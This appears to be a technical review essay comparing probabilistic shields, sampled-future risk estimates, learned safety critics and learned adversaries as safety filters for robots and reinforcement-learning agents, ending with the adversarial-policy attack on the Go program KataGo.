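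The critic in *Recovery RL* is based on the assumption that the task policy continues with the filter running. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this critic can block actions from which a good backup policy could still recover.

Their safety theorem bounds the total risk by ε if the backup policy's risk from the start is below ε. The proof adds up the budgets of the approved actions but omits the risk taken before the first approval. Suppose ε is 10 per cent, with budgets of 1 per cent for the first step and 9 per cent for the second. Every possible first action has a 9 per cent risk of failure, and the backup policy has no risk after that. The shield rejects the first proposed action, but the backup action carries the same 9 per cent risk. If the task policy's next action has a risk of 8 per cent, the shield approves it, and the total risk is about 16 per cent. The bound holds if the sum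 of the backup policy's initial risk and all the budgets is at most ε.

In small, finite environments, RECREG can use a known model, estimate one from experience, or learn the probability of a violation without a model. All three methods assume that if an action is too risky, this will become apparent within some finite number of steps H*. In tests on small simulated tasks, the shield nearly always reached the required safety level, and most of the exceptions were in the larger environments.

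When RECREG has to estimate the model, its guarantee demands a great deal of data. The program must have tried every action in every state a number of times proportional to

(H* / ε')² × |S| × log(|A| |S| / δ)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε' is the permitted estimation error and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With only 100 states, H* = 10 and ε' = 0.01, the first two factors already come to 100 million. The requirement includes the dangerous actions, so a robot that learned only from its own experience would have to take the risks the shield is meant to prevent before the guarantee applied.

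## Judging futures by probability instead of the worst case

In the braking example, the gameplay filter rejects the acceleration because the car would crash if the brakes delivered less than 4.4 m/s². Suppose every value between 4 and 6 m/s² is equally likely. Values below 4.4 make up a fifth of that range, so the probability of a crash is 20 per cent. A filter that accepts a 1 per cent risk would reject the acceleration, while one that accepts 25 per cent would allow it. If the wall were 20.3 metres away instead of 19, the probability would be about 1 per cent, but a worst-case filter would still brake.

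### The case for accepting some risk

Engineers often know more about how frequent disturbances are than about how bad they can get. A manufacturer can measure the brakes of thousands of cars without knowing how weak the weakest brakes on the road will be. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, argue that known bounds on disturbances are uncommon in practice and make controllers too cautious. Some disturbances, such as errors in a robot's estimate of its own position, may have no bound. In that case the robot will eventually leave its safe set whatever the controller does, so a filter can offer at most a high probability of safety over a limited time. Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, use estimates from data to bound the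 probability of a violation, without assuming a particular shape for the distribution.

Classical shields block actions that carry even a tiny risk of failure. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this may rule out most actions. A worst-case filter still leaves some risk, because a disturbance outside D can always occur, but its designers don't quantify that risk.

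### Counting failures in sampled futures

To estimate the risk of each proposed action, the filter in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, Li and Xu, 2021) simulates up to K futures. Each future is a reach-avoid test like a gameplay match, except that the program draws the disturbances at random from an assumed distribution. If any future fails the test, the backup policy takes over.

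The value of K follows from a short calculation. If the true failure probability is at least ε, a single future succeeds with probability at most 1 − ε, and K futures all succeed with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴷ. To keep the chance of a wrong approval below δ, the filter needs

(1 − ε)ᴷ ≤ δ, or K ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the smallest such K is 299, so a filter must sample 299 futures without a failure to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Claiming a rate below one in 10,000 at the same confidence takes 29,956 futures. A worst-case match needs only one rollout, provided that the adversary finds the worst disturbance.

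With ε and δ both set to 1 per cent, the filter took about three seconds per action on a simulated cart balancing a pole. Bastani and colleagues estimate that robust model predictive shielding, which uses samples to estimate the region the cart could reach, would have taken more than half an hour.

The main tests used 59 futures per action, enough to limit the failure rate to 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Neither the cart nor a simulated bicycle failed in 100 runs. But the bicycle stopped and made no further progress in about half of its runs, probably because an obstacle was in the way. Accepting some risk therefore did not make this filter permissive.

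The method also keeps some worst-case reasoning, because proving that the backup controller can hold the machine in the target set requires a bound on the largest disturbance.

### How small risks add up

Even when the risk of each step is limited, risk can build up over a whole journey. Mestres and colleagues prove that if every step is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, then H steps are safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴴ. If δ is 1 per cent, this guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps safely, though the real chance may be much higher.

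Bastani and colleagues bound the risk of an endless run by giving each step a smaller allowance than the one before, using the same formula as the budgets in *RECREG*. Smaller allowances require more samples, so with total allowances of 5 per cent each for ε and δ, the filter needs 114 futures at the first step and about 4.2 million at the hundredth. Bastani and colleagues expect practical systems to use constant values instead, which gives a guarantee for each step but not for the whole run.

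Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on total risk and leave alone every policy that meets it. Suppose a coin toss sends a car to one of two junctions, where the driver can stop or drive on into a certain crash, and the designer accepts a total crash risk of 50 per cent. A driver who would stop at only one junction, left or right, meets this limit. A driver who would stop at neither always crashes. When a driver at the left junction proposes to drive on, the shield has no information about what that driver would have done at the right one. To leave both acceptable drivers alone, the shield must allow driving on at either junction, which also allows the driver who never stops to crash every time.

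Classical shields avoid this conflict because they accept no risk. As a compromise, Heck and colleagues build shields from recorded histories, gradually allowing more behaviour while keeping the total risk within the limit. A permissive shield of this kind can require many histories.

### Sampling futures in a learned world model

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, don't use a ready-made simulator. While a program learns to play Atari video games, they train a world model, a neural network that predicts how the game will develop. The program sees the screen and receives labels for unsafe events, such as a car crash. At each step, the filter samples 512 futures of 15 steps from the world model, with the task policy in control throughout, to estimate the risk of carrying on with the task. If this risk is too high, a backup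 policy trained to avoid violations takes over.

Prediction errors build up in long simulations, so a safety critic estimates what happens after the fifteenth step, extending the lookahead to 30 steps. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), by the same researchers, illustrates the benefit with a robot about to step onto a conveyor belt that leads to a vat of acid. A two-step simulation ends while the robot is still on the belt, but a critic can learn that the belt is dangerous.

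The filter in the Atari experiments allows a 10 per cent risk of a violation within the lookahead. It reserves nine percentage points for estimation error, so at least 99 per cent of the sampled futures must be safe. A state with a true risk of 5 per cent is within the limit, but the filter will almost always intervene there.

The guarantee applies to each state the filter approves, and it depends heavily on the world model. To estimate the risk to within an error e with confidence 1 − δ, the number of futures m must satisfy

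m ≥ (2/e²) ln(2/δ)

With 512 futures and e = 0.09, the confidence is about 75 per cent. With a perfect model, a tighter formula would give more than 99.9 per cent. The theorem also requires that, in every state, the model's probability for any event at the next step be within e/n of the true probability, where n is the number of lookahead steps. For 30 steps, the permitted error is 0.3 percentage points. Goodall and Belardinelli concede that this is a strong assumption.

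The program was trained once on each of five games. In a martial arts game, the same learning method had about 427,000 violations without the filter and 11,000 with it. In a racing game, violations fell only from 168,000 to 132,000. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) moved to simulated robots, where results varied widely between runs. The paper attributes this to the task policy repeatedly heading for an unsafe region while the filter kept braking. Penalizing the task policy for unsafe behaviour during training made learning more stable.

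### A threshold that follows the critic's errors

A safety critic needs no sampled futures at runtime, but the designer has to choose its threshold without knowing how large the critic's errors will be. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a method that adjusts the threshold while the machine runs. It uses conformal inference, which turns a record of past prediction errors into a margin for the next prediction.

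After each step, the filter compares the critic's estimate with an updated value based on the new camera image and records how much too high the estimate was. It then adds a margin q to the threshold for the next action. The margin is large enough to cover a share 1 − αₜ of the recorded errors, and αₜ changes at every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each such miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which makes the filter stricter, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. The two effects balance when one step in five is a miss, so the long-run rate of misses converges to α, even if conditions differ from those in training.

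This guarantee, which Huriot and colleagues call soft, holds only on average, so all the misses could occur while the car is passing obstacles. A miss is also different from a crash. The updated value comes partly from the same critic, so the filter can't detect a mistake that the critic makes both before and after the step.

ACoFi was tested on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles. With a fixed threshold, the car spent 140 of every 1,000 steps in states with a negative safety value. With ACoFi and α = 0.1, it spent 20, but goals reached per run fell from 1.16 to 0.80. The learned critic also produced these safety values, so they are weaker evidence than a count of collisions would be.

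### Between the average and the worst case

Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, let the designer choose a point between the average outcome and the worst one. They score an uncertain cost C by

R(C) = (1/β) ln E[exp(βC)]

where E is the average over all outcomes and β sets the aversion to risk. Suppose a crash costs 1 and anything else costs 0. Accelerating toward the wall then has an average cost of 0.2, which is also the score when β is close to zero. The score rises to 0.30 for β = 1, 0.84 for β = 10 and 0.98 for β = 100. With a large β, a crash dominates the score even if it is unlikely.

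Each of several robots runs its own filter and knows the others' current states but not their next actions. The filter assumes the other robots will take the most harmful actions, and it applies the risk score to noise and model uncertainty. If no action passes, the robot stays close to a policy already known to be safe.

The theorem bounds the probability of failure over K steps from each state in a given set. The guaranteed probability of safety includes the factor (1 − exp(−βη))ᴷ⁻¹, where η is an extra safety margin required at each step. Lederer and colleagues set η to zero in their simulations. This makes the factor zero for any run longer than one step, so the theorem gives those runs no guarantee. They also estimated each average from only five samples. If one outcome in five is a crash, five samples will include no crash about a third of the time. Violations still became rarer as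 β increased, with two, three or four robots.

### A guarantee about needless intervention

Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, use sampling to limit how often a filter intervenes unnecessarily. Their model has no disturbances, so the filter samples sequences of future actions rather than disturbances. It allows the proposed action if at least one sampled sequence would keep the vehicle safe afterwards, and it stores the best one as a backup. If every sequence fails, the vehicle follows the backup stored earlier. As long as each stored sequence ends in a state where the vehicle can remain safe, such as a standstill, safety follows by induction, regardless of the number of samples.

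The number of sequences affects how restrictive the filter is. By the theorem, with 757 sequences, whenever the filter intervenes, a new sequence drawn in the same way would be safe with probability at most 10 per cent. The probability that this bound fails is at most 10⁻¹⁶.

In 100 simulated crossings with five vehicles, the filter reduced the runs with a collision from 15 to none. It intervened in 38 runs, at least 23 of which would have had no collision anyway. This is consistent with the theorem, which counts only sequences that the filter is likely to sample. If the filter rarely samples a swerve to the left, it may brake even when there is a wide gap on that side. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is therefore not an absolute measure of restrictiveness.

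### Rare disturbances and wrong distributions

The main objection to random sampling is that it rarely finds the worst disturbance. This hardly matters for the car, whose only disturbance is the strength of its brakes. One random future in five ends in a crash, so a sample of 14 has a more than 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But a sample of 299 will almost certainly miss the six-number push from the domain randomization example, which turns up once in a million draws.

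A defender of sampling can answer that the filter's guarantee was only a failure rate below 1 per cent, which holds. The formula for K doesn't include the number of disturbance variables, so 299 futures give the same guarantee for a legged robot as for a car.

This answer is sound if the assumed distribution is right. If the simulator draws each sideways push independently, it will almost never produce fifty in a row to the same side, but a person leaning on the robot will. The car's 20 per cent has a similar weakness. If brake strength depends mainly on wear, one car in five will crash every time it tries this manoeuvre and the others never will, so a filter that assumes the average risk won't protect the owner of the worn car.

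*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) allows for errors in the assumed distribution. It extends gatekeeper, the filter that tests many possible moments for switching to the backup policy. For each moment, the new version samples futures from the assumed distribution and counts a future as a failure if its safety margin is below L × r, where r is the furthest any disturbance would have to move to turn the assumed distribution into the true one, and L is the most the margin can change per unit of disturbance. The filter picks the latest moment at which the estimated risk, with an allowance for sampling error, is low enough. The method ran on simulated systems as complex as a fighter jet with 12 state variables.

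Suppose engineers have tested only newer cars and assume that braking is uniformly distributed between 4.5 and 6 m/s², when the true range is 4 to 6. None of the sampled futures ends in a crash, so ordinary sampling approves an acceleration that has a 20 per cent risk of one. The largest shift between the two distributions is 0.5 m/s², and the margin changes by at most 3.8 metres per m/s², so the corrected filter counts as a crash every sampled future in which the car stops within 1.9 metres of the wall. These make up 40 per cent of the samples, twice the true risk, and the filter rejects the acceleration.

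The correction works here because r is known. When r is unknown, Cherenson and colleagues treat it as a tuning parameter, which leaves the designer with much the same problem as choosing D. If r is too small, the filter can still approve the crash, and if it is too large, the filter can become as cautious as one that considers only the worst case.

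## Does simulation predict failures better than a critic?

A simulated match and a safety critic can classify the same action differently, one as safe and the other as unsafe. Researchers can determine which is right with a grid calculation, but only for machines with up to about six state variables. Hsu and colleagues ran such a test with the five-variable car from the *ISAACS* study. For robots with more state variables, researchers have to count falls and crashes.

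### A race car with a known answer

Hsu and colleagues tested several filters with the same driving program, a trajectory planner that penalizes collisions but doesn't rule them out. The exact solution supplied the worst disturbance at every step. Each filter started from 395 states from which the driving program alone would fail but the learned fallback policy could still keep the car safe. A crash therefore meant the monitor had left the driving program in control for too long. The results are averages over three training runs.

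| Monitor | Safe runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Critic, threshold 0 | 94 |
| Critic, threshold 0.05 | 100 |
| Simulated match | 99 |
| Robust rollout, 50 steps | 100 |

The difference between 94 and 99 per cent, about 24 crashes against 4, is too large to be luck. But a filter that switched to the fallback policy at the first step and never switched back would also have scored 100 per cent, so how often a filter intervenes matters too. The robust rollout and the critic with the higher threshold both intervened more often than the simulated match, which came close to the exact solution in safety and in how rarely it intervened.

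Hsu and colleagues tuned the threshold of 0.05 by hand and could confirm that it was high enough because they knew the worst disturbance. They point out that such tuning is difficult before a real deployment. Nobody can compute the worst disturbance for a robot with 36 state variables, so a threshold that passes every test may still be too low.

Some of the crashes at threshold 0 may come from the filter's rule rather than from errors in the critic. The rule, as given by Hsu and colleagues, checks the value of the car's current state, not the value after the proposed action. Suppose the true value is 0.03 and the proposed action would lower it by 0.05. Even with a perfect critic, the filter would allow the action, and the car could then no longer avoid a crash. A match would catch this because it starts by simulating the proposed action. A threshold of 0.05 would also catch it, which may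 partly explain why such a small change worked so well.

The match was also weaker than it could have been, because this version had no target set and approved any action after which the simulated car avoided failure until the end of the horizon. The remaining 1 per cent of crashes could therefore come from too short a horizon as well as from a weak adversary.

Hsu and colleagues also compared the critic's judgements directly with the exact solution. The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4 per cent and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4 per cent. Although it was this cautious, it still let the car crash in 6 per cent of runs. The error rates cover states all over the road, while the test runs started in dangerous states with a driving program that was heading for failure. In those runs the critic had to decide near the edge of the safe set, where a small error can change the answer and one wrong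 approval can be enough for a crash.

The simulated matches made mistakes too, wrongly predicting safety in 12 per cent of the states from which the worst disturbance would have defeated the fallback policy. That rate isn't comparable with the critic's 1.4 per cent, because it excludes the states in which the fallback policy succeeds.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a similar check on critics for another system small enough to solve exactly. One critic received the true state and the other received only camera images. The image-based critic was nearly as accurate, so most of its error probably came from learning the safety values rather than from interpreting the images.

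### When the simulator is exactly right

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh and colleagues compared rollouts with a critic on a simulated three-wheeled car. The car had to learn to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall, and to drive fast around a circle without crossing the wall. Both tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of test environments. Because the task policy was still learning, the filters had to handle both its early mistakes and its later, more skilful driving.

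Both filters used the same learned fallback policy. The rollout filter simulated up to 100 steps and approved an action if the car could slow almost to a stop without a violation. It had no violations in five training runs on each task. The critic filter had some, and two standard learning methods without a filter had more.

Violations still occurred with the critic even though Oh and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and kept the one that best combined high reward with few violations. That threshold was 0.4 for the goal task and 0.1 for the circle task, so the same car needed a different threshold when its surroundings and task changed. The rollout filter used the same horizon and stopping condition for both tasks.

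The test had no adversary, and the rollouts ran in the same simulator as the car. The predicted future was therefore correct by construction, and Oh and colleagues describe the perfect record as expected. The experiment does show that a critic's approximation errors can cause violations even without any surprise from the environment. It can't show how well a simulated match works when the adversary is weak or the simulator is inaccurate.

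### Trials on walking robots

Nguyen and colleagues tested both approaches on a physical four-legged robot, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40. The robot had to walk to a goal while a person tugged at it with a rope, and a force gauge on the rope recorded each pull. In a second test, it crossed a two-by-four-metre area with a 15-degree slope along one edge and two foam mounds, 5 and 15 centimetres high. The simulator used for the matches assumed flat ground, so this terrain was outside the operational design domain.

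| Test | Simulated match | Critic | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe runs under tugging | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Safe runs on irregular terrain | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

With ten runs each, the difference between 7 and 4 safe runs could easily be chance. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, two equally good filters would differ by at least this much about 37 per cent of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference on irregular terrain, since equally good filters would differ by at least that much only about 3 per cent of the time. It is less likely still for the match's lead over the unfiltered robot under tugging, where the figure is about 0.3 per cent.

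The tug counts are weaker evidence than they look. If every tug were an independent trial, chance alone would produce the match's advantage about 5 per cent of the time. But tugs in the same run are not independent, and each fall ended a run. The 3 and 6 tugs that the robot failed to withstand are the same 3 and 6 falls in the first row, so the second row adds only that the robot survived more tugs between falls when it used the match.

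The forces also varied because a person applied them. About 38 per cent of the tugs in the match trials were clearly above the 50-newton limit of the design domain, compared with 46 per cent in the critic trials, so the critic had a slightly harder test. However, all three falls with the match happened in runs that included a pull of at least 52.7 newtons, so they do not contradict the claim that the match protects the robot within the domain. With the critic, the robot fell in at least one run in which the force never exceeded 40 newtons, which the filter should have handled.

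On the irregular terrain, the critic did no better than having no filter, although it intervened about as often as the filter that simulates a match. In one run with the critic, the robot stayed upright but never reached the goal. Nguyen and colleagues searched for the critic's best threshold in simulation and used it unchanged on the robot. The critic may have done poorly partly because that threshold suited the simulator better than the robot.

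Results from the simulator fit this explanation. Nguyen and colleagues played 1,000 simulated games with each filter from the same starting states. Against random pushes, the robot avoided falling in 84 per cent of games with the match and 86 per cent with the critic. When they sampled only extreme pushes, it avoided falling in 89 per cent with the match and 86 per cent with the critic. Neither filter did consistently better against trained attackers. The match had a large advantage only on the physical robot, where the samples were small.

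Nguyen and colleagues also tested the match on a second four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. They kept all the training settings from the S40 and changed only the robot model and a few inputs for foot contact. The robot was safe in 8 of 10 runs with the filter and in 7 of 10 with the manufacturer's own controller, a difference too small to show that either is better. The result is still respectable for a filter transferred to a new robot without retuning. The Go2 trials included no critic filter, so they don't compare simulation with a critic. Nguyen and colleagues also warn against drawing fine distinctions from the hardware results.

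### A critic filter that intervenes earlier

The critic filter on the S40 switched abruptly to the fallback policy when the estimated safety value fell below the threshold. Oh and colleagues later showed, in 2026, that a critic can do much better with a different rule for intervening. Their robust Q-CBF makes small corrections to the task policy's actions well before the robot reaches the edge of the safe set.

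The Q-CBF was tested on a simulated Go2 robot with 36 state variables. The robot had to walk forward while an adversary pushed its torso with up to 50 newtons, and a run counted as a failure if a corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. In 50 trials per condition, the robot stayed safe in 100 per cent of runs with the Q-CBF, 38 per cent with a switching filter based on learned safety values, and 16 per cent without a filter. These differences, particularly the one between the two filters, are too large to plausibly be chance.

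Oh and colleagues attribute the switching filter's failures to errors in the learned values, which intervening at the last moment makes worse. If a critic slightly overestimates safety, a filter that waits until the value is nearly zero may act when recovery is already impossible. A filter that starts correcting earlier has some room for error. The switching filter also made the robot jerk back and forth between the two policies, which often stopped it from making progress. Small corrections also did better than switching in the rubber-duck experiment by Chuang and colleagues.

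The 2026 study included no filter that simulates a match, so it can't show whether the Q-CBF predicts failures better or worse than simulation. But it weakens the evidence from the S40 trials, because they compared the gameplay filter with a type of critic filter that performs poorly on a similar robot. A Q-CBF might have matched or outperformed the gameplay filter. The gameplay filter also switches abruptly, so it too might benefit from earlier and smaller corrections.

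The Q-CBF scored 100 per cent against pushes from the same trained disturbance policy that it uses at runtime to predict the most harmful push for each action it considers. The test therefore included no push that differed from the filter's prediction, and an adversary trained separately would have been a harder test.

### Where the errors come from

In theory, a match should be more accurate than a critic from the same training run. The critic learns what happens when the fallback policy plays against the adversary in the simulator, so the two share some errors. If the simulator overestimates how well the robot's feet grip the floor, both will be too optimistic. If the adversary overlooks a dangerous push, both can miss it. But the critic also has to compress the outcomes of all possible games into one network, which adds errors that the match doesn't have.

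These extra errors can occur in any state. The critic's training targets include its own predictions for the next state, so a mistake about one state can spread to the states that lead to it. Engineers can find some of these errors by testing, but a correct prediction in one state doesn't guarantee one in a slightly different state. Nguyen and colleagues report that in practice they often found the critic unreliable, too cautious, or both.

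A match avoids this by running the actual fallback policy from the robot's current state. If the filter wrongly approves an action, either the adversary missed a dangerous disturbance or the simulation differed from reality, perhaps because it started from a wrong estimate of the robot's state. A short horizon could also cause wrong approvals, but the requirement to reach the target set turns most of these into unnecessary interventions. In a simulated test by Nguyen and colleagues, the robot never fell with this requirement, even when the filter looked only ten steps ahead. When the filter required only that the robot not fall during those ten steps of the match, the robot fell more often than with no filter.

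Knowing the possible sources of error also helps engineers after an accident. Suppose a robot falls although the simulated match against the adversary predicted that it would be safe. If engineers recorded the pull that brought it down, they can replay that pull in the simulator. If the simulated robot also falls, the adversary missed an attack that the simulator can reproduce, and more adversarial training may help. If the simulated robot stays up, the model or the state estimate is probably wrong. After a critic's mistake, the same replay might reveal a faulty simulator, but it wouldn't show which other states the critic misjudges.

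If the simulator is badly wrong, every prediction it makes can be wrong too, and a critic trained partly on data from the real robot might then be more accurate. The two methods are also not fully independent, because the adversary learns from the critic and can miss the same failures.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the broader question of whether to reason with a model or predict danger directly. The paper's monitors watch a system through noisy sensors and estimate the risk of a safety violation. In one example, vehicles on the ground may make it unsafe for an approaching plane to land. One type of monitor is a classifier trained to recognize danger from past observations. The other learns a hidden Markov model, which describes how the system's unseen state changes and what the sensors are likely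 to show in each state.

Limited data leave the probabilities in such a model uncertain, so Skurka and colleagues give each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The monitor then calculates the highest risk these ranges allow. In their experiments, these monitors were safer and more accurate than classifiers trained on the same amount of data.

This supports using an explicit model, but the comparison isn't quite even. The model-based method also requires engineers to specify, from their knowledge of the system, the possible states and which transitions between them can occur, and the classifiers don't receive this information. The monitors also calculate probabilities in a finite model, without a learned adversary or a fallback policy, so the result doesn't establish whether a simulated match is better than a critic for a walking robot.

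### The missing comparison

None of these studies tested a gameplay filter against a Q-CBF. A fair test would give both the same fallback policy and include a switching critic filter, to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the intervention rule. The attacks would have to come from adversaries that neither filter uses for its predictions. The experimenters would also have to fix all thresholds beforehand and report how often each filter intervened, since a filter can look safer by taking control more often.

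Ten runs per filter would not be enough. If the true rates of safe runs were 70 and 40 per cent, as in the S40 tugging trials, researchers would need about 40 runs with each filter to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That many runs would be laborious on a physical robot but easy in simulation.

Much of what such a test needs already exists. Nguyen and colleagues built a gameplay filter for the Go2 in the PyBullet physics simulator, and Oh and colleagues built a Q-CBF for the same robot in the MuJoCo simulator. Both studies set the force limit at 50 newtons. An experimenter could let the robot walk in MuJoCo while the gameplay filter ran its matches in PyBullet, to test whether its predictions hold despite differences between the two simulators. Jaime Fisac of Princeton co-authored both studies and the race-car and Safety Gymnasium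 comparisons, so a test by an outside group would be particularly useful.

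## Can a learned adversary stand in for the worst case?

A gameplay filter approves an action after the simulated machine has beaten one opponent, but its guarantee has to cover every disturbance in D. Let A be the score of the match against the learned adversary, and W the score against the worst disturbances in D. The adversary also chooses from D, so the worst case can't be milder than the match:

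W ≤ A

If A is negative, W is negative too, so a lost match shows a real danger as long as the model is accurate. If A is positive, W can have either sign, because a stronger adversary might have won.

In the braking-car example, suppose the adversary has learned to weaken the brakes only to 4.6 m/s². The simulated car accelerates, brakes and stops after 18.4 metres. The wall is 19 metres away, so A is 0.6 metres and the filter approves. With brakes at 4 m/s², the car would need 20.4 metres, so W is −1.4 metres. The simulator and the fallback policy are both perfect here, so the entire 2-metre error comes from the adversary. Hsu and colleagues point out that a poor fallback policy is less harmful, since it only makes the filter more cautious.

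### Measuring the gap on the race car

Hsu and colleagues ran the learned fallback policy for their simulated race car from each of the 91 million cells of the grid. Against the worst disturbance from the exact solution, the policy failed in 10.4 per cent of the states that a perfect controller could have kept safe. When they replaced that disturbance with the learned adversary, the simulation predicted that the policy would survive in 12 per cent of the states where it had failed.

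The learned adversary therefore won from 88 per cent of the states where a win was known to be possible. Many of those wins were probably easy. If the car is moving fast and is a few centimetres from an obstacle, almost any disturbance will cause a crash. Near the edge of the safe set, where a filter's decisions are difficult, only a precise attack works. Even so, the car stayed safe in 99 per cent of runs with the match-based filter. The adversary failed to win from 12 per cent of the winnable states, but a misjudged state causes a crash only if the task policy steers the car into that state.

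The exact disturbance is optimal against a perfect controller, but the learned fallback policy isn't perfect. A disturbance optimized against that policy might make it fail from more states than the exact disturbance does, so the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

### How hard a person has to pull

No exact solution exists for a walking robot, so Nguyen and colleagues measured how much force their S40 robot could withstand when a person pulled it with a rope from the left and the right, at low and high angles. They tested one policy trained against an adversary and another trained with the same reach-avoid objective under random disturbances. The table gives the largest force withstood, in newtons.

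| Controller | Left, low | Left, high | Right, low | Right, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against an adversary | 100.5 | 150.3 | 121.6 | 121.9 |
| Trained with random disturbances | 46.4 | 43.0 | 57.2 | 72.1 |
| Task policy | 83.2 | 96.9 | 82.8 | 59.0 |
| Complete fallback policy | 87.1 | 61.1 | 99.3 | 59.1 |

Nguyen and colleagues write that the adversarially trained policy can withstand 150 newtons from all directions, but their measurements support this only for high pulls from the left, and the lowest figure is 100.5 newtons. The policy still withstood 1.7 to 3.5 times as much force as the randomly trained one. The randomly trained policy couldn't withstand even the 50 newtons of its design domain from the left, and it did worse than the ordinary task policy in three of the four directions.

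In the last row, the complete fallback policy, which combines the learned network with the stance controller, withstood less force than either part did alone. Some figures may understate the force the robot could withstand, because in some tests it moved in the direction of the pull and ten attempts produced no larger force.

These results are good evidence that a learned adversary finds dangerous pushes that random sampling misses, but much weaker evidence that it finds the worst one. A person pulling a rope isn't a worst-case opponent either, because they can't time a pull to the hundredth of a second.

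### A new attacker for each controller

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a much harder test in simulation, which they call a bespoke ultimate stress test. For each finished controller, they trained a new adversary specifically to defeat it. They then played every controller against every adversary for 1,000 games, using the same set of starting states for each pairing. The table shows the percentage of games in which the robot didn't fall.

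| Controller | Attacker trained on fallback network | Attacker trained on task policy | Attacker trained on gameplay filter | Attacker trained on critic filter | Random pushes | Random extreme pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback network alone | 37 | 38 | 17 | 44 | 88 | 85 |
| Task policy alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gameplay filter | 42 | 35 | 3 | 45 | 84 | 89 |
| Critic filter | 37 | 34 | 10 | 44 | 86 | 86 |

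Under random pushes, both filters kept the robot safe in well over 80 per cent of games. Against its own attacker, the critic filter kept the robot safe in 44 per cent of games, and the gameplay filter in only 3 per cent. Testing with random pushes alone would not have revealed these failures.

The gameplay filter fell in 55 to 65 per cent of its games against the other three attackers, so Nguyen and colleagues are wrong to say that only its own attacker exploits it. The table does show that the filter's own attacker was the most damaging one for every controller that ever survived an attack. Nguyen and colleagues say the filter's robustness pushed this attacker to learn effective attacks, which then also worked on the other controllers.

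The explanation for the strong attacker is also doubtful. Against the other three attackers, the gameplay filter did only one to five percentage points better than the critic filter. That is a small difference in robustness to explain such a large difference between their attackers. One training run may have found a better attack than the others. Training several attackers per controller, from different random seeds, would help distinguish between these explanations.

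The critic filter survived 44 per cent of games against its own attacker but only 10 per cent against the attacker trained on the gameplay filter, so the higher figure doesn't prove that it is robust. Its own attacker had trained only against the critic filter and still missed a much stronger attack. The fallback network's survival rate likewise fell from 37 per cent against its own attacker to 17 per cent against the gameplay filter's. Since an adversary trained against one fixed controller can be this far from the worst case, there is little reason to trust one that trained against a changing controller and is then used to test a new task policy.

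Under the strongest attack, the gameplay filter also did worse than its fallback network, with 3 per cent against the fallback's 17. This shouldn't happen with a correct monitor, because the filter would let the task policy act only when the fallback could still save the robot afterwards. The most likely cause is that the monitor wrongly approved some of the task policy's actions, though the filter's stance controller may have contributed.

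The filter failed the test by the worst-case standard that Nguyen and colleagues defend, though not every fall counts against the monitor. From some starting states, the robot may fall under attack even if the filter intervenes at once. The attackers could also change the force faster than any person could.

### The same problem in Go

Go programs provide more evidence, because they are far stronger at their game than any walking robot is at staying upright. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, using its network to suggest moves for both players. The search may therefore miss an attack that the network never suggests, and the adversary in a gameplay filter has much the same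 weakness.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. They trained an opponent on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. This opponent won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a search setting well above the best human level. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture.

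More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games with ten million search steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

KataGo beats professionals and the attacker beats KataGo, but the attacker loses to amateurs, so opponents can't always be ranked from weak to strong. This matters for safety filters because a robot that survives a very strong adversary may still fall to one that most other robots would survive. The Go researchers note that a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on how badly a program can lose to a perfect opponent.

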